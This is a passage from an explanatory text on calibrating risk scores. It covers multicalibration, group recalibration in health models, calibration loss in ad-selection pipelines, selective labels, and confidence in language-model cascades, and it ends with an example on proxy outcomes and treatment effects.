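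They also tested the methods on the pooled cohort equations, using the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), an American study that followed its participants for more than ten years. At a threshold of 7.5%, ordinary logistic recalibration came close to the highest achievable net benefit for all 4,830 eligible participants, so a specialised method could add little. Apparently the equations overestimated risk regularly enough that stretching and shifting the scores corrected them near the threshold.

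Among the 538 Black men, the average score was 12.5% and the event rate was 7.1%. After a correction for testing on the same men used for recalibration, the standardized net benefit was 0.165 with ordinary recalibration and 0.295 with the weighted method. But the group had only about 38 events, and the confidence intervals are wide, from −0.08 to 0.41 for ordinary recalibration and from 0.01 to 0.58 for the weighted method. Mishra and colleagues also chose this group because they saw room for improvement in their plot, which makes a favourable result more likely.

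*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* proposes adjusting the scores to reflect how harmful each kind of error is. The method estimates each patient's risk many times on resampled data, ranks the estimates from lowest to highest, and trains a model to predict a value at a chosen point in that ranking. If underestimating a risk is five times as bad as overestimating it, that point is about five-sixths of the way up. This could suit a patient who reads the number and decides informally what to do. A clinic that has already derived its threshold from the gain G and the loss L should avoid it, because it would count the harm of missed cases twice.

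### A separate map for each group

If a score is too low for one group and too high for another, a single map can't fix both, so each group needs its own. The clinic's blood pressure score gives 0.10 or 0.25. The map for smokers changes these to 0.22 and 0.46, and the map for non-smokers changes them to 0.04 and 0.18, which restores the full table. Unlike a single map, separate maps can change the ranking between groups. A smoker who had 0.10 now ranks above a non-smoker who had 0.25.

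Errors in real models differ enough between groups to make recalibrating each group separately worth considering. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports that the pooled cohort equations overestimated risk among Kaiser members in Southern California by 68% for White women and 125% for Black men. Recalibration brought the average prediction closer to the observed risk in every group defined by sex and race except White women.

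A correction that works for one set of patients may not work for another. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* reports that, in Singapore, recalibrating the version of the equations meant for White Americans improved calibration for both sexes and all ethnic groups in one cohort. In a second cohort, the recalibrated equations still did better than the original, but some errors remained for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

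Separate maps can conflict when groups overlap. A 70-year-old woman who smokes belongs to at least three groups, and their maps may give her three different scores. The clinic could instead fit a map for each combination of characteristics, but most combinations would have too few patients.

### The multicalibration loop

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) solve the problem of overlapping groups by making one correction at a time. They introduce *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The collection can be very large, such as every group that can be defined by combining four features.

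Their algorithm is a loop:

1. Start with any scores, such as the same number for everyone.
2. Look for a group and a narrow range of scores in which the average score differs from the outcome rate by more than a set tolerance. Ignore combinations with too few people.
3. Add the difference to the score of everyone in that combination.
4. Repeat until no such combination remains.

Suppose the clinic starts with 0.16 for everyone and checks three overlapping groups: smokers, patients with high blood pressure, and all patients.

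| Step | Group and current score | Patients | New score (outcome rate) | Fall in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smokers at 0.16 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.0059 |
| 2 | High blood pressure at 0.30 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.0026 |
| 3 | High blood pressure at 0.16 | 300 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | Smokers at 0.30 | 200 | 0.22 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | All patients at 0.16 | 400 | 0.04 | 0.0058 |

The clinic has to return to the smokers in step 4 because step 2 moved some of them to a higher score, and those still at 0.30 have a rate of only 0.22. After five corrections, the clinic has the full table.

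This loop can't run forever, even though a correction may make an earlier group miscalibrated again, because every correction reduces the average squared distance from E[Y|X], as the last column shows. If a combination contains a share w of the patients and its average score is wrong by d, correcting it reduces this distance by w·d². The distance starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero. If the loop ignores combinations with fewer than 1% of patients and gaps smaller than 0.05, every correction reduces the distance by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections.

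By the same argument, multicalibration need not make a model less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if the loop starts from an existing model and changes its scores a lot, the new scores are closer to the truth.

In practice the clinic has only a sample, not the true rates, and its earlier corrections determine which combinations it checks next. Because it tests the same outcomes repeatedly, it could end up correcting for chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with a technique from data privacy that limits how much any one patient's outcome can affect the results of these checks. The sample size they prove sufficient grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups raises it little unless the new groups are small. It rises eightfold if the smallest group is a quarter of the size, and about 45-fold if the tolerance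 is halved.

Computing time is another limit, because the basic loop has to check every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for very large collections of groups, finding a miscalibrated group is in general as hard as *agnostic learning*, the task of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels better than chance. Computer scientists believe that no fast method solves this task in general.

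### One score for many decisions

A calibrated score can still do worse than a rule that uses other features. At a threshold of 0.20, the clinic earns 100 units with the blood pressure score and 150 with the rule "treat smokers".

If the score were calibrated among smokers as well as overall, this couldn't happen. Among smokers with a score of s, the outcome rate would be s, so treating them would do good on average exactly when s is at least t. The same would hold for non-smokers, so no rule based on smoking could beat the threshold rule, whatever the threshold.

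In 2021 Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues extended this idea beyond thresholds and called it *omniprediction*. An omnipredictor is a single set of scores that can be adapted to any loss in a large family by a simple calculation. The adapted scores do about as well as the best rule in a comparison class trained for that loss. According to Rossellini and colleagues' summary, multicalibration achieves this for all convex losses that don't change abruptly. A charity could then keep the same model when postage rises, or when it decides that underestimating donations is worse than overestimating them, without going back to the training data. The guarantee covers only rules in the comparison class, so a rule that relies on a group outside the collection may still do better.

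### Two hospital applications

The largest medical test of the loop, *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021), comes from Israel. It applied an adapted version to the pooled cohort equations, which predict cardiovascular risk, with 1,021,041 patients, and to FRAX, which predicts fracture risk, with 1,116,324. The groups were combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Before recalibration, both calculators were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups. The algorithm reduced the variance of mean calibration across groups by 98.8% for the pooled cohort equations and 94.3% for FRAX.

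They fitted the corrections on 70% of the patients and measured the results on the other 30%, so the improvement isn't just from fitting random patterns in the data. But conditions were unusually good, because every group had at least 5,000 people. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review, also points out that nobody tested the corrected scores at another institution.

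A simpler method was enough at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system whose MUST-Plus model helps dietitians decide which patients to assess for malnutrition. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, compared the model's scores with the dietitians' diagnoses. They fitted a single logistic recalibration for patients of all races, using nearly 50,000 patients from 2021 and 2022, and tested it on 17,278 patients from 2023.

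| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average calibration error before | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Average calibration error after | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Brier score before | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Brier score after | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Most of the error was an overestimate common to both groups, so a map fitted without regard to race could remove much of it. The recalibrated scores were still slightly more extreme for White patients than for Black patients.

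Recalibration also changed which patients were predicted to be malnourished. Each hospital predicted malnutrition when a score was above its cutoff, which was between 0.44 and 0.58 and had been chosen for the old, inflated scores. With the corrected scores, the share of malnourished patients above the cutoff fell from 75% to 35%, and the share of other patients above it fell from 26% to 7%. For every 1,000 patients, about 232 of them malnourished, that means missing 93 more cases to avoid 146 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than about 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment, and few dietitians would agree that it is. Liou and colleagues expect a lower cutoff to restore the share of malnourished patients detected. With calibrated scores, the hospitals could calculate that cutoff from the harm of each kind of error.

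### Multicalibration at Meta

The loop needs a list of groups, which engineers at Meta often could not supply. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that needs only a list of features. It fits decision trees that predict the outcome from those features and the current score. The trees' branches replace the groups and score ranges in the original loop. For example, a branch might contain users under 25 in one country with scores below 0.3. The algorithm then repeats the process with the corrected scores and stops when another round would increase the logarithmic loss on held-out data.

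Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 147 models in use at Meta. For 27 of them, they ran live experiments comparing MCGrad with the existing version, which already used Platt scaling. MCGrad did significantly better on 24, and Meta adopted it for those. For the other 120, they compared each model's test results with and without MCGrad. Logarithmic loss improved for 88.7% of these models, ECE for 86.0%, and the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a model ranks rare positive cases, for 76.7%.

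The median fall was 1.4% in logarithmic loss and 54% in expected calibration error (ECE). Some models got worse. In a second round with 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad results and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data.

These are impressive results for a correction applied to models already in use, but the reported production measures cover all users together, so they aren't direct evidence about groups. Platt scaling can't change a ranking, so the improvement in ranking shows that MCGrad also worked as an additional predictive model, finding patterns the original had missed. In theory, better calibration for groups and better prediction go together, since correcting a miscalibrated group reduces squared error. But someone who wants to know whether a particular group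 now gets accurate scores would still have to check that group.

### Does ordinary training already calibrate groups?

Critics of special algorithms say that a well-trained model is usually calibrated within groups anyway. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt gave a theoretical reason in 2019. Suppose a model's average squared error is ε above that of the best predictor that uses both the features and the group. Then the average gap between the score and the group's outcome rate at that score is at most √ε, because the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. The gap must therefore approach zero as the model approaches the best predictor. The clinic's blood pressure score has an excess error of 0.0102, so its average gap can be at most 0.101, and the actual gap is 0.09.

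*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in practice and noted that multicalibration had received little systematic testing. Models with good overall calibration after training tended to be fairly well calibrated across groups too. Isotonic regression, which ignores groups, was often competitive with algorithms designed for multicalibration.

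Tax and colleagues dispute this. On 11 public datasets, they measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. With the same groups that Hansen and colleagues had used, MCGrad reduced this measure by 54% on average, the original loop by 36% and isotonic regression by 16%. With a much larger collection of groups, the reductions were 56%, 1% and 10%, respectively. The starting model was a logistic regression, which is too simple for some of these datasets and so leaves more miscalibration to correct. The two studies are compatible if special algorithms help mainly when the original model is poor. The original loop also did worse than isotonic regression on the larger collection, as Hansen and colleagues might have expected.

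The theoretical argument also gives only a weak guarantee for small groups. For a group that makes up a share w of the population, the limit on the average gap is √(ε/w). If ε is 0.0001 and the group is 1% of patients, its scores could still be off by ten percentage points on average. The argument also applies only to the population that supplied the training data. PREVENT was trained on millions of people, but its calibration still differed between groups at Kaiser.

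### Small groups and missing labels

Correcting a small group's scores can make them less accurate. If n people share a group and a score, and their true rate is r, the corrected score has a random error whose average square is r(1 − r)/n. With a true rate of 10% and 50 people, the correction helps on average only if the old score was wrong by more than 4.2 percentage points. With 5,000 people, the figure is 0.4 points. Barda and colleagues' minimum group size and MCGrad's stopping rule both reduce this risk by leaving some errors uncorrected.

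Using the same tolerance for everyone can also be unfair to low-risk groups, because an error of two percentage points is half of a 4% risk but only a twentieth of a 40% risk. In *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023) warn that decision-makers could learn to distrust the scores of particular groups for this reason, and they propose limiting the error as a proportion of the outcome rate.

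Sometimes the clinic doesn't know who belongs to a group, or the law forbids it to use that information. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see an advantage in defining groups by any available features, because the algorithm then doesn't have to single out people by race or sex. For example, a lender could run the loop over groups defined by income, savings and employment instead of race.

Recalibrating on permitted features can correct a score's errors for each race only to the extent that those features account for the differences in outcomes between races. If applicants of two races have the same permitted features but different outcome rates, no recalibration map based on those features can be accurate for both. The lender can then at best measure the remaining error, and only if it may collect data on race for that purpose.

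## Why can a calibrated score fail inside a recommendation pipeline?

A search engine that shows advertisements scores each ad once but may use the score several times. When a user types a query, the system retrieves ads whose advertisers chose matching keywords, and a model scores them. Filters then remove some of them, an auction ranks the rest, and the results page displays the winners. The ads that reach the auction aren't a random sample of the ads the model scored, so scores calibrated across the full set can be miscalibrated for the ads that remain.

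A step that keeps the 200 highest-scoring ads, for example, uses only the order of the scores. But an auction typically ranks ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, so the size of the prediction affects who wins and what advertisers pay. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes companies that bid in these auctions for many advertisers. They base each bid on the ad's predicted value, so predictions that are too high can lead them to overcharge their clients.

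The size of a score also matters when a system applies a quality cutoff, such as "remove any ad with less than a 60% chance of being relevant", because the cutoff is a threshold on an expected outcome. It matters too when a system blends several scores into one, for example by adding predicted relevance to predicted revenue, because a score that is too high gets too much weight.

### When calibration survives selection

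A score that is calibrated for one set of candidates may not be calibrated for another, because the condition E[Y|S] = S is about an average over the set. Suppose the heart attack clinic refers only its smokers to a specialist, who receives their blood pressure scores but no other records. The scores were calibrated across all of the clinic's patients, but for smokers they are only about half as high as they should be.

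Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, give an exact condition for when this happens. Let A be 1 if a candidate survives a step in the pipeline and 0 if not, and let R = Y − S be the *residual*, the gap between outcome and score. Among candidates who share a score,

E[RA|S] = P(A=1|S) · E[R|A=1, S],

because RA is zero for everyone the step removes. By the definition of covariance, the left side also equals Cov(R, A|S) + E[R|S] · P(A=1|S). If the score was calibrated before the step, E[R|S] is zero, which leaves

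E[Y|S, A=1] − S = Cov(R, A|S) / P(A=1|S).

The left side is now the calibration error among survivors. It is zero exactly when the covariance is zero, so a calibrated score stays calibrated among them if and only if survival is uncorrelated with the residual at every score.

Suppose 1,000 ads have a score of 0.10 and 100 of them are relevant. A filter keeps 200 of the 1,000.

| How the filter chooses | Relevant ads among the 200 | Relevance rate | Score |
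|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 on average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With a signal that favours relevant ads | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| With a signal that favours irrelevant ads | 5 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

The second row is Somani and colleagues' example. The covariance is (40 − 0.10 × 200)/1,000 = 0.02, and dividing by the survival rate of 0.2 gives an error of 0.10. A filter that uses only the score can't cause such an error, because it can't distinguish between ads with the same score. It must keep all 1,000, remove them all, or choose at random.

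If a score is calibrated within every group that a filter can distinguish, it stays calibrated whichever groups the filter removes. For example, if the specialist's patients arrived with scores from the clinic's full table, referring only smokers would leave those scores calibrated, since the table is correct for smokers. But later steps in a pipeline often use information that the scoring model never had, such as bids or business rules.

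### The Microsoft Ads study

Somani and colleagues at Microsoft Ads measured calibration at several points in the pipeline for search ads. They used relevance as the outcome instead of clicks. Each pair of a query and an ad got a yes-or-no relevance label under fixed criteria, whether or not any user saw the ad. These labels made the study possible because an ad that a filter removes can't get clicks. Even for displayed ads, clicks are hard to interpret because they depend partly on the ad's position on the page.

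The table shows the expected calibration error in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

| Where measured | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 156 | 185 |
| Before the auction, original score | 784 | 809 |
| Before the auction, refitted score | 314 | 234 |
| Displayed ads, original score | 633 | 711 |
| Displayed ads, refitted score | 233 | 143 |

The error grew four- to fivefold between the model's output and the auction, although the scores stayed the same. Among the highest-scoring ads, the actual relevance rate was 6 to 24 percentage points below the score.

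Somani and colleagues split the average residual among survivors into three parts. *Inherited error* is the average error already present before filtering. *Composition shift* arises when filtering changes the mix of scores, so errors that used to cancel no longer do. *Residual shift* arises when survivors have different outcomes from other candidates with similar scores, which is the covariance in the formula. In Region 1 the three parts were +0.1, +0.2 and −7.5 percentage points, and in Region 2 they were −0.8, −0.1 and −7.0. Nearly all of the error was residual shift, so recalibrating the model at its output would have barely helped.

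The ads that survived the filters were less relevant than their scores predicted. This is surprising, because filters would be expected to remove bad ads and leave ads that are more relevant than predicted. Somani and colleagues don't identify the rule responsible. Some step may favour ads with high bids, and some advertisers may bid high on queries only loosely related to what they sell.

To fix this, they recalibrated the score just before the auction, using ads that had reached that point. They fitted an isotonic regression to about 500,000 labelled ads from an earlier week. Then they ran a 20-day randomised experiment on 5% of searches in two regions, comparing the original score with the recalibrated one and keeping everything else the same.

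| Change with the refitted score | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ad coverage | −3.1% | −9.2% |
| Click rate | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| Users who quickly returned from an ad | −1.2% | −2.4% |
| Revenue | +0.2% (not significant) | −0.1% (not significant) |

The original scores were too high, so irrelevant ads passed the quality cutoff. With the refitted scores, users saw fewer ads and were more likely to click on the ones they saw. The click rate rose by less than coverage fell, so total clicks probably went down, but Microsoft lost no measurable revenue.

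The experiment doesn't show that recalibration was the only way to get these results. Raising the quality cutoff on the original scores could have removed the same ads, since the refitted scores keep the original order. Refitting also changed how relevance counted in the auction, which a higher cutoff would not do. A third arm with the original scores and a higher cutoff would have separated the effect of removing ads from the effect of changing the auction.

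Somani and colleagues also simulated selection on public data about videos and ads. They calibrated a model of clicks, then kept 10% of the candidates according to a second model that predicted a different outcome, such as a purchase. When both models used the same features, the average residual moved by less than one percentage point. When the second model had features that the first one lacked, it moved by 6.8 to 7.7 points in the ad data but by less than one point in the video data. The direction of the error was also hard to predict. In the video data, the click scores were too low for the remaining candidates whether the filter kept those with the highest predictions or those with the lowest. A developer who knows only that a filter uses extra information therefore needs labels for the candidates it keeps to tell how to correct the score.

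### Picking the highest of many scores

Suppose two ads each have a true click rate of 0.5, and a model independently gives each a score of 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability. Each ad's score is right on average. But the system displays the ad with the higher score, and the higher score is 0.6 three times out of four, so the displayed ad's score averages 0.55 while its true click rate is still 0.5. Fan and colleagues, who give this example, call this overestimate *maximization bias*. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be a bidder who has overestimated the prize's value.

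The scores in this example aren't calibrated, because ads with a score of 0.6 get clicks only 50% of the time. The example is therefore consistent with the rule that selecting on a calibrated score is harmless. Before selection, the overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average. Selection keeps more of the overestimates, which is a composition shift. If the model had given both ads their calibrated score of 0.5, choosing between them by score would have caused no error.

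Fan and colleagues correct for this bias by measuring how noisy the model is. They train it twice on the same data with different random settings and compare the two sets of predictions. If noise accounts for 5% of the variation in log-odds across candidates, they move every log-odds 5% of the way towards the average. This doesn't change the ranking, and it needs no click data for ads that nobody has seen.

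A test of the method used 15 million records from the advertising company Criteo, with the test data altered to make clicks rarer than in training. Among the 2% of ads with the highest scores, the original model predicted 3.2% too many clicks. With Platt scaling it predicted 1.6% too many, and with the new correction 0.4% too few. But these figures compare only total predicted and actual clicks. Expected calibration error, which measures accuracy at individual scores, was 0.023 with the new correction alone, 0.018 with Platt scaling alone and 0.016 with both.

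Picking the candidate with the highest score can also make a calibrated score unreliable if the candidates have something in common. Some language-model systems generate many answers to a question and return the one that a second model, called a verifier, scores highest. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that single answers the verifier scored at 80–90% were correct 92% of the time. When the system picked the highest-scoring of 32 answers, those with scores in the same range were correct only 78% of the time.

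The difference comes from the losing scores. If an answer wins with a score of 85%, the other 31 all scored lower, which suggests that the question is hard and that the verifier may be wrong about the winner too. Answers that scored 80–90% were correct 98% of the time when the competing answers had high average scores, but only 76% of the time when they had low ones. Selection depends on the competitors' scores as well as the winner's own. Somani and colleagues list choosing the top k candidates as a harmless kind of selection, but it is harmless only if the competitors' scores carry no further information about a candidate's outcome.

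Selecting the best of several answers can also make a threshold fail. In another test, Zhuang and colleagues wanted at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong and chose each threshold with a statistical test on labelled answers. The error rate exceeded 5% for 44 of 67 combinations of models when they chose thresholds using individual answers and then applied them to the best of 16. It exceeded 5% for none of the combinations when they chose thresholds using answers that had already been selected as the best.

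### Learning only from selected candidates

A pipeline also limits which outcomes its developers can learn from. Fan and colleagues point out that click models are trained on ads that won past auctions but must score a much larger set, including kinds of ads the system has rarely or never shown.

Human decisions create the same problem. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge grants release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term *selective labels* for data in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants, so a model that works well for them may not work as well for the rest.

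This is the reverse of the Microsoft problem, because developers have outcomes only for released defendants but need to score all defendants. If judges used only the recorded features, released and detained defendants with the same features would be equally risky, and a model could learn the right risk for any kind of defendant that judges sometimes release. But judges also see things that aren't recorded, such as a defendant's behavior in court. If they use this information well, the defendants they release are less risky than those they detain with the same records. A score calibrated on released defendants would then be too low for detained defendants.

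*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when decision-makers use only recorded information. For example, if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes for those defendants, and giving more weight to other cases can't supply them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. The company could easily check a model where it was stricter than the loan officers, because it knew whether the borrowers the officers had approved repaid. Where the model was more lenient, the officers had refused the loan, so there was no repayment record. Suppose officers approve 70% of applicants with a given score, and 10% of those default. Without repayment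 records for the other 30%, the default rate for all applicants with that score could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 37%, if all of them would have.

Random assignment can narrow this range. D'Amour discusses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on trials in which some officials receive a model's advice and others don't. Such a trial can measure how much the advice improves the officials' decisions, but it gives only a range for how well the model would do by itself, because officials in both groups refuse some people the model would approve.

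Courts sometimes provide similar evidence without a planned trial. In New York City, bail judges are assigned almost at random. If one judge releases more defendants than another, the extra releases reveal outcomes for people the stricter judge would have detained. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* uses this assignment to correct for the missing outcomes, and its corrected predictions are more accurate than the usual ones.

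### Why refitting on winners can cycle

An advertising company could respond to these problems by refitting its scores to the clicks on displayed ads. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) shows why repeated refitting may never produce stable scores. The refitted scores change which ads win, and the new winners can have a different click rate.

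In their example, two ads have the same raw score, so any recalibration must give both the same new score, p. Displaying an ad costs 1, and the system displays every ad whose bid multiplied by p is at least 1.

| | True click rate | Bid | Displayed if p is at least | True value of displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ad | 0.7 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| Second ad | 0.1 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.8 |

If p is 0.7, the system displays both ads and observes an average click rate of 0.4. Refitting lowers p to 0.4, so only the first ad appears, and the click rate is 0.7. Refitting then raises p back to 0.7, and the cycle repeats. No value of p that leads the system to display ads is calibrated for those ads.

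The best decision is to display only the first ad, which requires p to be at least 0.25 but less than 0.5. But the first ad's click rate is 0.7, so the system makes the best decision only if the score is wrong. This can't happen when everyone has the same threshold and the score is calibrated for the whole population. Here each ad's threshold depends on its bid, and the ad with the higher bid also has the higher click rate.

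Refitting can also settle on a bad result. In another of McMahan and Muralidharan's examples, here with 201 ads, one ad has a bid of 2 and a click rate of 0.5. Another hundred have a bid of 1.9 and always get a click, and the last hundred have a bid of 1.8 and never do. With p = 0.54, the system displays the first 101 ads, which are worth 90 in total. Their click rate is almost 1, so refitting raises p to almost 1. The system then displays all 201 ads, which are worth −10 in total and have a click rate of exactly 0.5. Refitting lowers p to 0.5, and the system displays only the first ad, which is worth nothing. That ad's click rate is also 0.5, so the score is calibrated for the ads displayed and refitting stops.

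McMahan and Muralidharan prove that these problems disappear if neither the bid nor the query adds information about the average click rate beyond what is in the score. Then a single set of scores can both be calibrated for the displayed ads and lead to the most valuable choices. They consider this assumption strong but not unrealistic, because click models already use the query and advertisers know less than the search engine. They suggest testing it with experiments that randomly vary the mix of displayed ads.

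Microsoft's refit is less likely to cycle because it uses all ads that reach the auction, including those that lose. Some risk remains, since filters and models may later change in response to the corrected scores, so Somani and colleagues recommend refitting periodically.

### Passing uncertain cases to a second model

A *cascade* of language models saves money by sending each question to a small model first. The small model's confidence is a score for the outcome "this answer is correct", and the cascade sends the question to a larger model only if that score is below a threshold. The larger model therefore receives a selected population of questions.

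Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, calibrate each model separately. They accept the small model's answer when its confidence is at least as high as the large model's overall accuracy. If the threshold is τ, the small model's average calibration error is ε, and the cascade accepts a share q of its answers, the accepted answers have an accuracy of at least τ − ε/q. With a threshold of 0.80, an error of 0.03 and half of the answers accepted, this lower bound is 0.74.

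They also prove that a single threshold is the best rule for a calibrated small model, but the proof assumes that the large model's error rate doesn't depend on the small model's confidence. This is doubtful, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Suppose the large model is right 90% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time on questions where the small model's confidence is 75%. The rule would send those questions to the large model, which costs more and gets more of them wrong.

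Zhuang and colleagues found evidence of this kind of dependence. In seven pairs of models, they passed 30% of cases to the larger model. After ordinary calibration, its confidence on those cases exceeded its accuracy by 2.3 to 8.4 percentage points. They then used a form of group calibration, fitting a separate isotonic map for each range of the smaller model's confidence, which brought the difference to between −0.6 and +0.5 points.

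A fixed discount on the second model's confidence would not have worked everywhere. Another system passes uncertain decisions to a reasoning model, and its public records show that the second model's confidence on those decisions ranged from 10.7 points too low to 18.1 points too high. Low confidence in the first answer can mean that the question is hard for both models, or that a model can solve it easily with more computation. The corrections also depend on the data. Across all the kinds of selection Zhuang and colleagues tested, corrected scores were still up to 6.1 points too high on unfamiliar datasets.

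In *Conformal Cascade*, Dou, Lian and Li (2026) try to guarantee a low error rate without calibrated confidence. For each question, a model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. If the set contains only one answer, the cascade accepts it; otherwise, it consults the next model. With K models, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most Kα, or 10% for two models with α = 5%. To reduce this limit to α, Dou and colleagues must assume that each model's guarantee still holds among the questions for which the cascade stops at that model. Their measurements are consistent with this assumption but don't establish it, because they checked the error rate over all questions, not separately among those that stopped at each model.

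For many cascades, ranking cases well matters more than calibration. Zhang and colleagues report that their cascade had an average accuracy 1.9% higher than the large model alone and avoided about 47% of calls to large models. Part of the accuracy gain may come from combining both models' answers on some questions. In their main test, an existing cascade method called margin sampling was at most 1.2 percentage points less accurate than theirs at about the same cost.

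*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) studies cascades that grade students' work. The cascade of Claude models agreed with the reference grades as well as the large model alone did, and it cost 76% less. With Gemini Lite as the small model, the cascade saved money but was less accurate, because Gemini Lite reported nearly full confidence in every grade and its scores couldn't be used to choose which cases to pass to the large model. Recalibration can't fix this, just as it couldn't fix the clinic's constant score.

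Passing more cases to the next model in a cascade doesn't always help. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests cascades that look for unsupported statements in language model output. For three types of error, accuracy was highest when the first model passed on 20–30% of cases, but for another type, passing on any cases made the results worse.

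## Is the predicted outcome the right quantity to put a threshold on?

The heart attack clinic's threshold of 0.20 is right only if the clinic's goal is to prevent heart attacks, the drug prevents the same share of them at every level of risk, and the scores predict patients' risk without the drug. If any of these assumptions is false, the clinic can select the wrong patients even with a perfectly calibrated score.

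### When one outcome stands in for another

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

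The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so anyone checking its calibration by group would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Although the hospital used the same cost threshold for both groups, Black patients generally had to be sicker than White patients to be enrolled automatically.

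In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the paper lists other barriers to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. An accurate prediction of cost underestimates the needs of patients who get less care, so more data on costs would not have helped.

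They then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Predicted outcome | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
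| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the predicted outcome from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of those selected. A better-known figure from the same study, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not known in advance, so a better model might not produce such a large change.

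Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the predicted outcome to an index of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758. They kept the kind of data and the training process the same, so the choice of outcome explains the improvement.

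Even the number of chronic conditions isn't quite the right quantity, because the programme may not help the sickest patients most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems want to find the patients who would benefit most, and that they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs.

### Who responds because of the treatment?

Suppose a company phones subscribers to persuade them to renew. Some would renew anyway, some will renew only if they get a call, some will never renew, and some would have renewed but cancel because the call annoys them. The company can't tell which type a subscriber is, but it knows how long each has subscribed. The table gives invented figures for three groups of 100 subscribers.

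| Subscribers | Renew anyway | Only if called | Never | Put off by a call | Renewals without calls | Renewals with calls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 10 | 65 | 5 | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| Second year | 40 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 45 | 65 | +20 |
| Longer | 70 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 85 | 75 | −10 |

A model that predicts renewal without a call would give the groups perfectly calibrated scores of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.85. If the company has enough staff for 100 calls, phoning the subscribers least likely to renew would gain five renewals, the same as it could expect from phoning 100 people at random. Phoning those most likely to renew would lose ten. The best choice is the middle group, which would gain 20, but no single cutoff on the renewal score selects that group alone.

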